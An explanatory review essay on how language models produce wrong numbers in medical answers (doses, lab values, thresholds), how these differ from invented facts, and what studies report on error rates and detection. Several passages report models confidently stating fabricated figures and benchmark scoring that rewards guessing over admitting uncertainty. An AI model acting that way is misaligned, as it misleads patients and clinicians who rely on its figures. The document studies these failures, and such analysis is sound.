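# Wrong Numbers in AI Medical Answers, and How They Differ from Invented Facts

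## Numbers in medical answers and how language models produce them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer medical questions for patients and doctors, and many of those answers contain numbers. A wrong number is one that disagrees with the patient's record, the accepted source or the correct calculation. It can be a dose, a laboratory value or a cut-off, and it can appear in a paragraph that names a real drug and gives otherwise sound advice. Writers on AI usually call such errors hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as true. They use the same term for invented facts, such as a drug or a clinical trial that does not exist. If the two kinds of error differ, a check that catches one may miss the other.

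Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined medication advice from OpenEvidence, a search and decision-support tool for clinicians, and found a dangerously high dose of a heart drug, according to the UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). The tool does not seem prone to inventing references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 4,979 citations it returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the references supported the clinical claims. A reader who checks only that the sources exist could easily miss a wrong dose.

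### The numbers in a medical answer

A dose is the amount of a drug that a patient takes at one time or over a day, usually in milligrams (mg) or micrograms (mcg, thousandths of a milligram). For children, and for many hospital drugs, the prescriber starts from a dose per kilogram of body weight. A child who weighs 12 kg and needs paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram should get 180 mg. But the parent measures out a liquid, so the answer also needs a concentration, the amount of drug in each millilitre. British pharmacies sell paracetamol for younger children at 120 mg per 5 mL and for older ones at 250 mg per 5 mL. With the weaker liquid, 180 mg is 7.5 mL. The same volume of the stronger liquid contains 375 mg, about twice the intended dose, even though 7.5 mL was correct for the weaker one.

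Dose calculations for drugs pumped into a vein also involve time. Noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure in shock, might be infused at 0.1 mcg per kilogram per minute. For a 70 kg adult, that is 7 mcg a minute, or 420 mcg an hour. If the bag contains 16 mcg per mL, the pump must deliver about 26 mL an hour. Confusing minutes with hours at any step changes the result by a factor of 60.

A laboratory value is a measurement on a sample from the patient, such as a blood potassium of 4.2 mmol/L. A reference range is the interval the laboratory expects in healthy people, roughly 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L for potassium, and it depends on the test method, age and sex. A threshold is the value at which the recommended action changes. Under US labelling, doctors should not give metformin, the common diabetes drug, to patients whose estimated kidney filtration rate is below 30 mL/min/1.73 m², and they are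 advised against *starting* it in patients between 30 and 45. An answer that gives 45 as the level for stopping metformin is wrong, but plausible because 45 is a real cutoff for starting it.

How much an error matters depends on the drug. Doctors presume a double dose of a single medicine to be safe in most cases, although Kim (2018), in *Is there a significant adverse effect associated with double dose ingestion*, cautions that few data support this. Digoxin, a heart drug, has a much smaller safety margin. In heart failure, doctors commonly aim for a blood level of 0.5 to 0.9 ng/mL, and poisoning becomes common above about 2, so doubling the top of the target range brings it close to that level. Harvard RMF's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a case from before chatbots, in which an extra digit changed a rehabilitation facility's digoxin order from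 62 mcg to 625. A pharmacist overrode the computer's warning, and the patient took ten times the intended dose for four days. Her heart rate dropped into the 30s, her potassium rose to 7, and she died.

Even small errors in potassium dosing can cause lethal disturbances of heart rhythm, notes *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint on language models and potassium dosing. Gupta (2026), a physician and pharmacist at Johns Hopkins, recalls two-year-old De'Markus Page, who died in 2024 from an overdose of potassium phosphate after a hospital missed a decimal point. Human prescribers often make dosing errors too. Of 1,016 medication errors that US healthcare providers reported to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices between July 2023 and June 2024, 300 involved an improper dose or quantity, the most common type, according to Anesthesiology News' *ISMP* (2025). The reports were voluntary, so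 they include only errors that staff noticed and chose to report, and they can't show how often errors occur.

### From tokens to a dose

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as D/EEP/SEE/K. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends.

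A language model produces numbers the same way it produces words, one token at a time. The tokenizer that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023 cuts a run of digits into groups of up to three, so "62" is one token, "625" is another, and "62.5" takes three, including one for the decimal point. For a model with that vocabulary, a single choice between the tokens "62" and "625" can separate the correct digoxin order from the fatal one. Other tokenizers, such as the one in Meta's Llama 2, split every digit. With either kind, the printed dose looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 99% or 30%. Earlier research cited by Kalai and colleagues found that a model's internal activity carries some signal about whether an answer is accurate, but a reader of the answer doesn't see that signal.

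Tokens make some tasks with letters and digits hard for language models, but a model that works in steps can avoid much of the difficulty. The general claim that language models are bad with numbers is therefore out of date. Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026) make it in *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of AI in pharmacy, and mention the models that could not count the Rs in "strawberry". In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at 1.

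### Looking up and calculating

The description so far covers closed-book answering, in which the model has only the question and whatever training left in its parameters. In open-book answering, the model also receives the source text or the formula. Retrieval automates this step. Software searches a drug reference, a set of guidelines or the journals, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. In tool use, the model writes a request such as 15 × 12, an ordinary program runs it, and the result goes back into the text. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes both retrieval and tool use among the established methods for medical reasoning. OpenEvidence uses retrieval, and its company has partnerships with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network and, since December 2025, the American Diabetes Association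 (Pharmacy Times, 2026).

A dose copied from a current drug label is much more reliable than one recalled from training. The search can still fetch the wrong passage, such as the adult dose when the patient is a child, and the model still has to pick the right figure from a page with many. When Bergsbaken's group asked OpenEvidence about managing miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply to the question. *Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence* makes the general point that retrieving sources does not guarantee truth. Similarly, a calculator can do the arithmetic correctly and still return the wrong dose if the model enters the wrong number. If the model enters the 12 kg child's weight as 26, the figure in pounds, the program multiplies by 15 and returns 390 mg, more than double the correct dose of 180 mg.

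### The standard account of hallucination

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer the most influential explanation of why a model would give a dose when it has no good basis for one. Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of a huge body of text. The paper relates this to a simpler task: given a statement, decide whether it is valid. The test set is half true statements and half random errors, and any language model can serve as the classifier, by counting a statement as valid when the model's probability for it exceeds a set level. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

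$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies that pretraining tends to keep small. Birthdays are the standard illustration. For each person there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term nearly vanishes, and no pattern lets a model work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false ones. The paper also gives a rule of thumb for such arbitrary facts: if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday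 facts wrong.

This reasoning does not apply to every fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier paper, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucination on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Some medical numbers fit these exceptions. The usual adult dose of paracetamol appears in many documents, and multiplying a dose by a weight is arithmetic. But the adjustment of a rarely used antibiotic for a newborn with kidney failure may appear in only one document.

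Applying the birthday argument to doses is an inference, and the argument fits them only loosely. The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to one another, but doses cluster on round numbers and tablet strengths, and similar drugs often have similar doses. The guarantee also weakens when there are few possible wrong answers, because it subtracts 2 divided by the number of wrong options. That term is negligible for 364 wrong dates but is 0.22 for a drug with nine wrong strengths, enough to cancel a 20% rate. So a model has a better chance of guessing a dose than a birthday. Because of the same regularities, a wrong guess will tend to be a figure that some real drug or patient could have.

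Post-training, the second stage, is supposed to turn the raw model into a reliable assistant. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the errors that remain after it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about a dose. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess earns 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who tune for the score end up with a model that guesses. They propose stating a confidence level $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. At $t = 0.9$, a mistake loses 9 points and the same guess averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so the model scores better by answering "I don't know".

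This argument is about incentives, and the paper rejects the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A database of answers joined to a calculator would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to everything else. The paper also lists causes other than guessing. For example, models repeat errors in their training text, which in medicine would include outdated doses. The pharmacy literature has been less exact. Zhang and colleagues found that over 70% of the 272 sources in their review raised inaccuracy as a risk to patients, but most of those that mentioned hallucination did so in passing and did not examine what harm might follow.

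### Who asks

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) implied a figure of about 200 million, or one in four of some 800 million regular users. The July launch lets US users connect their medical records, including medications and laboratory results, so many answers will now depend on numbers that the user did not type in. The model can, for example, compare a new laboratory result with older ones.

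About a third of US adults use AI chatbots for health information, according to two independent surveys. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 22% use them for information about treatments, and 20% use them to help understand laboratory results. Use falls with age, from 44% of those under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over, who are the most likely to take several drugs at once. Only 5% of users call the information unhelpful. In a March poll, 32% of adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026).

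Estimates of how many doctors use AI vary by source. OpenEvidence's representatives told reporters that almost two-thirds of US physicians, roughly 650,000, actively use the tool, and a researcher studying its queries estimated that 60% were about clinical decisions, according to NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. The company also reported 30 million questions and consultations in May 2026, nearly twice the volume of six months earlier, according to The New York Times' *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026). The same article cites a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians in which 45% used the app. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and early February, suggests a lower figure. Although 72% of physicians had brought at least one AI application into their practice, only 39% used AI to summarize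 research and standards of care, the category closest to what OpenEvidence does. That 39% was three times the 2024 share. The physicians were most comfortable with patients asking AI about medications and side effects, which 68% sometimes or definitely wanted them to do.

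## Wrong numbers and invented facts: definitions and the case for a difference

A model can give the same wrong dose for several reasons, and a check that prevents one kind of error may not prevent the others. The usual term, "numerical hallucination", doesn't distinguish between them. *Benford's Curse* (2025), a study of how language models favour certain digits, notes that the term has no universally accepted definition and covers miscounting, miscopying and fabricated values. A single patient's case is enough to show how these errors differ.

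An 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg needs enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, for a clot in her leg. The usual dose is 1 mg per kilogram twice a day. US labelling cuts it to once a day if her creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast her kidneys filter blood, is below 30 mL/min. Her latest blood creatinine is 134 µmol/L, which is 1.52 mg/dL. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, with its factor of 0.85 for women, gives

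$$\frac{(140-\text{age})\times\text{weight}}{72\times\text{creatinine in mg/dL}}\times 0.85=\frac{60\times 60}{72\times 1.52}\times 0.85\approx 28$$

so she should get 60 mg once a day.

| What the model does | Clearance (mL/min) | Dose | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 28 | 60 mg once a day | None |
| Takes last month's creatinine, 100 µmol/L | 38 | 60 mg twice a day | Extraction error |
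| Enters 134 as if it were mg/dL | 0.3 | 60 mg once a day | Unit error |
| Works out 140 − 80 as 70 | 33 | 60 mg twice a day | Arithmetic error |
| Compares 28 with another drug's cut-off of 15 | 28 | 60 mg twice a day | Misapplied threshold |
| Finds no creatinine in the notes and writes "clearance 55" | 55 | 60 mg twice a day | Fabricated number |

Four of the five errors double her daily dose, and someone who reads only the recommendation can't tell which one occurred. The unit error implies that her kidneys have almost stopped working, but the dose is still correct because 0.3 is also below 30.

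In an extraction error, the model copies a real value wrongly or takes it from the wrong date, patient or field. In a unit error, it starts with the right value but converts it incorrectly. In an arithmetic error, it uses the correct formula, inputs and units but miscalculates the result. When it misapplies a threshold, it compares the patient's correct value with the wrong cut-off. A fabricated number has no source, record or calculation behind it. An outdated number has a source and was correct until someone revised it. The term "tenfold error" describes only the size of an error, since a slip in copying, converting or calculating can move a decimal point.

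*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer list of error types for grading medical calculations. It counts a forgotten 0.85 as a failure to adjust for demographics, separate from bad arithmetic. It also has a class for missing variables, where the model carries on without a weight or test result that the formula needs and could easily make one up.

Fabrication and miscalculation can be separate problems in practice. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes "numerical competence", the ability to compute correctly, from "numerical discipline", the tendency not to state figures without a basis. Li and Liu gave Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model from 2023, extra training on financial prose, and the share of its summaries containing a made-up sum of money rose from 5.4% to 82.5%. Adding finance questions and arithmetic practice did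 not stop the model making figures up, and the share reached 90.8%. The larger amount of training doesn't seem to be the reason, since the same amount of prose alone gave 64.6%, although that version often got stuck repeating a sentence, which lowered its count. The experiment covered only one old model, outside medicine.

### How published taxonomies sort the errors

Researchers have separated wrong numbers from invented things since at least 2023, when *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* gave "Numeric Nuisance" and "Generated Golem", an imaginary person, their own categories. The clearest medical version comes from Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), who drew up 13 types of error to plant in medical answers in *When Rubrics Fail*. A dosage error recommends the correct treatment with the wrong dose, frequency or timing, such as 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a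 mild headache. A threshold error recommends the correct action with the wrong cut-off or target. Evidence fabrication, a separate type, means citing a fictional study, statistic or guideline, so they group an invented statistic with an invented study rather than with a wrong dose.

Their clinical review gives a reason to separate wrong numbers from invented facts that doesn't depend on detection. Twelve clinicians and medical students judged a sample of 117 planted errors. They agreed strongly that wrong doses and thresholds could change a diagnosis or treatment, but agreed less about fabricated evidence, which affects a reader's confidence more than the clinician's actions.

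Some clinical researchers don't call a wrong dose a hallucination. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* lists wrong dosages and laboratory findings as "factual errors" and reserves "hallucinations" for content that the source documents do not support. This distinction can affect a study's findings. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a 2026 comparison of ward-round records for poisoned patients, counted inaccuracies and fabrications separately. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.62 inaccuracies per record and physicians averaged 0.42, and the difference across the groups tested was statistically significant. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.24 fabrications and physicians averaged 0.28, with no significant difference. A pooled count would have hidden that contrast, though "inaccuracies" here includes much more than wrong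 numbers.

Other schemes draw the boundary elsewhere. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) annotates errors in 4,000 Arabic answers on history, science, geography and Islam. It puts a wrong person and a wrong quantity in the same broad class, "Factual Contradiction", which accounts for 58.9% of the errors. In one example, the model names the right chapter of the Qur'an but gives verse 29 instead of 77. "Factual Fabrication", at 11.1%, covers invented entities, sources, events and explanations, and has no subtype for an invented number. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) similarly separates an "entity" error, which a reader can fix by swapping one item for another, from an "invented" entity that does not exist. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) reused that scheme and cited a wrong population figure as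 an example of an entity error. *FRED* (2025) adapted the scheme for finance and had to add a numerical class.

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) counts a wrong drug name and a wrong dose as one type, "medication error", such as aspirin 81 mg rewritten as 325 mg. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) has classes for outdated references and fabricated sources but none for numbers, so a wrong dose would have to go under factual errors or faulty reasoning, depending on its cause. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has a category in between, "Fictional Attribution", for made-up information about a real thing. A made-up response rate for a real drug would fit there.

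Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared many such schemes and found that their categories overlap many-to-many. Readers therefore can't compare two studies' counts of "fabrications" without checking how each study classified wrong numbers.

### Hard cases

Belikova and Rykov also distinguish between whether a statement agrees with the facts and whether the evidence supplied to the model supports it, two questions that the word "hallucination" conflates. A statement can pass either test and fail the other. The hypothetical cases below illustrate this difference.

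Suppose a model has no information about the dose of a rarely used antibiotic, writes 500 mg, and happens to be right. The number is fabricated but it isn't wrong. Researchers disagree about whether to call it a hallucination. *Face4RAG* (2024) applies the term to any content that a reader cannot trace to the reference, "even when it is factually correct". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, restrict it to confident incorrect answers, which excludes the lucky guess. The patient who takes this dose is unharmed, but the fabrication should matter a good deal to a hospital deciding whether to trust the model's next dose. Wang and colleagues describe a calculation that reached the correct value after several hallucinated steps, and a grader who looked only at the result would pass it. However, the stricter rule in *Face4RAG* also has drawbacks. *LLM-Generated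 Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* argues against treating every addition to a source document as an error, because patients need explanations that the document leaves out. A normal range added beside a laboratory result could be such an explanation.

In January 2013 the US drug regulator had manufacturers halve the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg. A model that now recommends that a woman start on 10 mg is giving an outdated number, but if it was given a 2012 label, it is reporting its evidence faithfully. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts a proposal to separate factuality, which is judged against an outside authority, from hallucination, which depends on whether the answer matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. Under that proposal, a 10 mg answer based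 on the old label is wrong but not hallucinated. It would also pass a citation check, since the old label is real and does give 10 mg.

Giving a child the adult dose is a similar case. A single adult dose of paracetamol is commonly 1,000 mg. For a 12 kg child, that is about 83 mg per kilogram, when the intended dose is 15. The 1,000 mg figure matches the adult row of the label. If the model had the label in front of it, this is an extraction error, a value taken from the wrong field. If it answered closed-book, the error is better described as a real value applied to the wrong patient. In both cases, a grader needs to know who will take the drug to judge whether the number is right.

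A number with the correct digits but the wrong unit is a wrong number. Digoxin at 62.5 mg instead of 62.5 mcg is a thousandfold overdose, and a program that compares only the digits would miss it. Wang and colleagues list treating a creatinine in µmol/L as mg/dL under both extraction and unit conversion. It seems simplest to treat the digits and the unit as one value and to call the mistake a unit error whenever it happens.

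Kim, Jeong and colleagues give the example "A Phase III trial confirmed 90% efficacy", about a trial that does not exist. There is no true value to compare the 90% with, so it is a fabricated number inside an invented fact, and discovering that there was no trial exposes both. If the trial were real and had found 40% efficacy, the 90% would be an ordinary wrong number, and finding the trial's registration would not reveal the mistake.

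Some quantities have no single correct value. High blood pressure starts at 130/80 in US guidelines and at 140/90 in those of European cardiologists. Farrow and colleagues illustrate a threshold error by changing a target of "below 130/80" to 135/85, but Britain's NICE sets 135/85 as the target for most adults who measure their pressure at home. A fair rule is to call a number wrong only if no accepted source gives it for that patient and setting. If one does, the fault is not naming the source. Rounding raises the same problem for calculations. The MedCalc-Bench test accepts answers within 5% of the right one, while *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) allows 1% for formulas. Under a 5% tolerance, an answer of 30.4 would pass when the true clearance is 29, even though the error would double the woman's enoxaparin.

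### The argument for a distinct failure mode

The case for treating wrong numbers as a separate problem has four premises:

1. A made-up name refers to nothing, so a search exposes it. Only comparison with the right value exposes a wrong number.
2. When models get a number wrong, they usually stay near the right size.
3. Reviewers judge numbers by size, so they accept a wrong one that falls within the plausible range, the values they don't bother to look up.
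4. Checks for invented facts do not test values.

Wrong numbers therefore get past people and software that would catch an invented fact. The claim about people depends on both premises 2 and 3, because if models' errors were wildly off, judging numbers by their size would work well. The claim about software depends on premises 1 and 4.

The first premise is the strongest. Kim, Jeong and colleagues use "Penmerol" as their example of an invented drug, and a pharmacist who looks it up in a drug reference will find no entry. Aspirin 325 mg, by contrast, is sold in any American pharmacy. Under Ye and colleagues' definitions, a wrong dose or laboratory value conflicts with the patient's record, whereas an invented fact is a claim for which the software can find neither support nor conflict.

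But a wrong name isn't always an invented one. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. A model that swaps them still names a real drug, and a search will confirm that it exists. For some numbers, though, a search will find no match.

| | Does not exist | Exists but is wrong here |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Penmerol" | Hydralazine given for hydroxyzine |
| Number | A 3.7 mg warfarin tablet | 1,000 mg of paracetamol for a 12 kg child |

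On this view, the real distinction is between the columns, roughly where Bekhouche and colleagues draw it, and a wrong dose belongs in the same category as a wrong drug. The objection seems right, but it leaves a difference of degree. Almost any round number is a correct dose of something, so wrong numbers should fall mostly in the right-hand column, while wrong names can fall in either.

The premise also assumes that the right value is hard to get. When the patient's record is available, a wrong number is easier to prove than an invented fact. For example, a wrong potassium result is easy to prove if the laboratory's figure is on the same screen. Ye and colleagues treat a direct contradiction as their most definite grade of error, and an unsupported claim as only suspicious, because something missing from the record may still have happened.

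A search also can't expose an error unless somebody runs it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists assessed a system's answers about scholarly papers. The system often made up parts of references, such as journal names and authors. The specialists rarely noticed, though one did because the garbled name was their own. They found such errors much more often once they had a checklist that prompted them to look.

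### Size, reviewers and checks

A guessed dose will probably resemble other doses and so may be near the right size, but a slip can produce a number that is far off. Reading µmol/L as mg/dL makes a creatinine value 88 times too high, and an extraction error can be any size. A value can also be typical of its kind without being near the truth. Li and Liu found that their fine-tuned models inserted the same stock figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", into summaries of unrelated companies. Such figures look normal in a financial report whatever the company's real revenue. If medical models behave the same way, premise 2 is false as worded, but the argument still works because it depends on the number looking ordinary to a reviewer.

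Wrong names may be just as ordinary. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Their theory explains both errors as plausible guesses at arbitrary facts and does not treat numbers differently.

To settle the premise, researchers would have to ask one current model matched questions about names and doses, without giving it sources. For the doses, they would report the ratio of each wrong answer to the right one and separate guesses from unit and copying errors. For the names, they would report how many of the wrong answers are real drugs and how many belong to the same drug class as the right one. Premise 2 would gain support if most wrong doses were within, say, a factor of two of the right dose. It would distinguish numbers from names only if wrong names were less plausible by some comparable measure.

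Premise 3 is a claim about psychology, and whether it holds probably depends on the reviewer. A children's pharmacist who dispenses paracetamol every day knows the dose and doesn't need to judge by size, while a patient may have no plausible range to judge with. "Penmerol" also sounds like a drug, so people may be judging names by appearance too. Kim, Jeong and colleagues say that medical errors in general are hard for readers without expertise to recognise because the language appears clinically valid. An experiment could settle the question by planting errors in otherwise identical answers. Some reviewers would see a dose 1.5 times too high, others a dose ten times too high, and others a drug that does not exist. If reviewers do judge by size, they should miss the small dose errors more often than either the large ones or the invented drugs. Giving half the reviewers a drug reference, and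 recording whether they opened it, would help show whether they missed errors because they couldn't detect them or because they didn't check.

The fourth premise is nearly true by definition if "checks for invented facts" means checks of whether something exists. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes one such test in the HalluLens benchmark, which uses questions about entities that never existed and rewards models for refusing or expressing doubt. A model could get full marks on it without being able to give a single correct dose. But HalluLens also includes PreciseWikiQA, which tests facts about real things. Software that breaks an answer into claims and looks up each one can also check numbers as well as names. Farrow and colleagues tried a checker of this sort, and it flagged planted dosage errors. So the premise holds for a narrow set of checks, and its importance depends on how many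 hospitals and companies rely on those alone. A fair trial would run one checker over the same answers, with a wrong number in some copies and an invented name in others. It would report false alarms as well as catches, since a checker could catch every error by flagging every sentence.

### One failure or several

A further objection is to calling wrong numbers and invented facts a single failure mode. Mao and colleagues split a clinical calculation into recalling the formula, extracting the patient's values and doing the arithmetic. A model can fail at any of these steps without making anything up. For example, it can use last month's creatinine because two results were side by side in the notes. If many wrong numbers arise like this, they are failures of lookup and calculation, and only the remaining, fabricated numbers are comparable to an invented trial. Li and Liu's results also suggest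 that the two faults are separate, since training that included arithmetic practice left their model fabricating more often. It would be odd to call them a single failure mode if a remedy for one does nothing for the other.

Kim, Gal and colleagues propose testing whether two kinds of error are distinct by checking whether methods of detecting and correcting them work better on one kind than the other. They classify errors, whether or not they involve numbers, by asking the model the same question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, without adding information. If any version brings out the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", because the model could access the knowledge but didn't use it. If none does, and no answer expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation". Across 14 published methods and two models, correction worked far better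 on semantic illusions. About ten rewordings were enough to give stable labels.

That distinction applies to both names and numbers. A model may have learned the usual dose of amoxicillin but get it wrong under one phrasing, and it may have learned neither the name nor the dose of a rare drug. To apply the test to medicine, researchers would need pairs of questions about the same drugs, one about a name and the other about a value. If the correct answer could be recovered equally often for wrong names and wrong numbers, and the same corrections worked on both, there would be little reason to think that the two kinds of error differ in origin. Wrong numbers could still be harder to notice, which is all that premises 1, 3 and 4 require.

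## How models get numbers wrong, compared with names

Two studies outside medicine report error rates for both numbers and names, and at first their results seem to conflict.

In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) turned 2,000 facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts, into questions such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered them without access to reference material. On the English facts, it got 34.2% of dates wrong, 31.7% of people and organisations, 16.5% of quantities and 12.8% of places. Dates and quantities are both numbers, but the model got dates wrong about twice as often.

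Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, studied 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote for a 2023 project. That project had already split each biography into short claims and marked them true or false. Yeh's group used GPT-4o to match those claims to the words in the biographies, then corrected its labels by hand. In the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date was right and the town was wrong. Numbers were part of a wrong phrase 36.2% of the time, compared with 30.9% for proper nouns and 13.4% for the names of people.

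| | GPT-4o, direct questions | ChatGPT, biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Dates 34.2%, quantities 16.5% | All numbers 36.2% |
| Names | People and organisations 31.7%, places 12.8% | Proper nouns 30.9%, of which names of people 13.4% |

Much of the conflict disappears when dates are separated from quantities. Most numbers in a biography are probably years and dates, and GPT-4o's error rate for dates is close to ChatGPT's for numbers, just as its rate for people and organisations is close to ChatGPT's for proper nouns. The match is partly luck, since the models and tasks differ. Still, biographies contain few quantities of the kind GPT-4o handled well, which elsewhere in *FactNet* include elevations, areas and heights.

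Yeh and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the low figure for people's names. The prompt asked for a biography of a named person, so ChatGPT only had to repeat the name. These repetitions lower the average for proper nouns, so the figure for the remaining proper nouns must be higher than 30.9%, perhaps as high as the figure for numbers.

Numbers may look worse than names partly because they come later in the sentence. Yeh and colleagues found errors in 9% of words among the first six in a sentence, 25% in the middle and 36% among the last six. Sentences in biographies tend to open with the subject's name and end with details, including dates. Part-of-speech taggers also usually class "March" as a proper noun and "1941" as a number, so one wrong birth date adds errors to both groups.

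The direct questions have weaknesses too. If the study's three language groups were equal in size, each English percentage rests on about 167 questions, which is too few to show a real difference between 34.2% and 31.7%, but enough to show that both differ from 16.5%. Software graded the answers by converting units and date formats, then comparing each answer with Wikidata. A stricter or looser rounding rule would change the score for quantities much more than the score for names.

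So neither study supports a general claim that models get numbers wrong more often than names. Error rates vary at least as much among kinds of number as between numbers and names. Both studies also tested models that OpenAI has long since replaced.

Shen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type. In 34%, the model confused related or similarly named entities. In 28%, it gave a date that belonged to another event, such as a death date for a birth date. Another 24% were wrong values with the correct units, and the remaining 14% included fabricated values with no clear source of confusion. The date errors are similar to giving an adult dose for a child, because the number is real but applies to something else.

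*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) reports a human check of 800 answers from real chats that took place between April and August 2023. The checkers found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers overall and in 60.0% of those on maths and number problems. The second figure covers every kind of hallucination in answers on that topic, including faulty algebra. In one example, the model failed to work out the prices of a bat and a ball that cost $1.20 together. Such failures are little evidence of how often models of the time misremembered numbers, and even less of how often current models do, since these are far better at mathematics.

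### Medical comparisons

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) put 160 questions about four European heart guidelines to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which answered without seeing the guidelines. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim in the answers with passages from the guidelines. The researchers then audited every claim it marked as contradicted, and an internist confirmed 59 distinct errors.

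Twenty-five of the 59 errors were wrong numbers in a cut-off, dose or boundary. Another 14 changed the strength or direction of a recommendation, for instance by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Eight gave the wrong formal grade for a recommendation or its evidence, and six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients. Only six were fabricated attributions, in which the model cited a part of the guideline for something that isn't in it.

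Wrong numbers were four times as common as fabricated attributions, but these figures are shares of all errors, not error rates. Heart guidelines are full of thresholds, and GPT-5.4 had instructions to state them specifically and without hedging, so its answers may have contained far more numbers than citations. If they contained ten times as many, a given number was less likely to be wrong than a given citation. A fair comparison would require the total number of claims of each type.

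The method was also better at finding wrong numbers than invented facts, because a wrong threshold contradicts the guideline and a made-up trial usually doesn't. The checking model would tend to label the trial "unverifiable" because the guideline never mentions it, and the audit would not cover it. In a second test, the internist read 100 claims that the checking model had accepted as supported. Five were wrong and none was fabricated, but for the same reason, that sample was unlikely to include a made-up trial.

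The errors the internist found still show how far off the answers were. Two answers put the threshold for a type of rapid heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, an error of 3%. Another gave a blood-pressure target that left out 130 mmHg, which the guideline includes. Masimov and colleagues describe most of the errors in their audit as near misses like these.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* found a similar balance in a system that reviewed real British patients' medicines.

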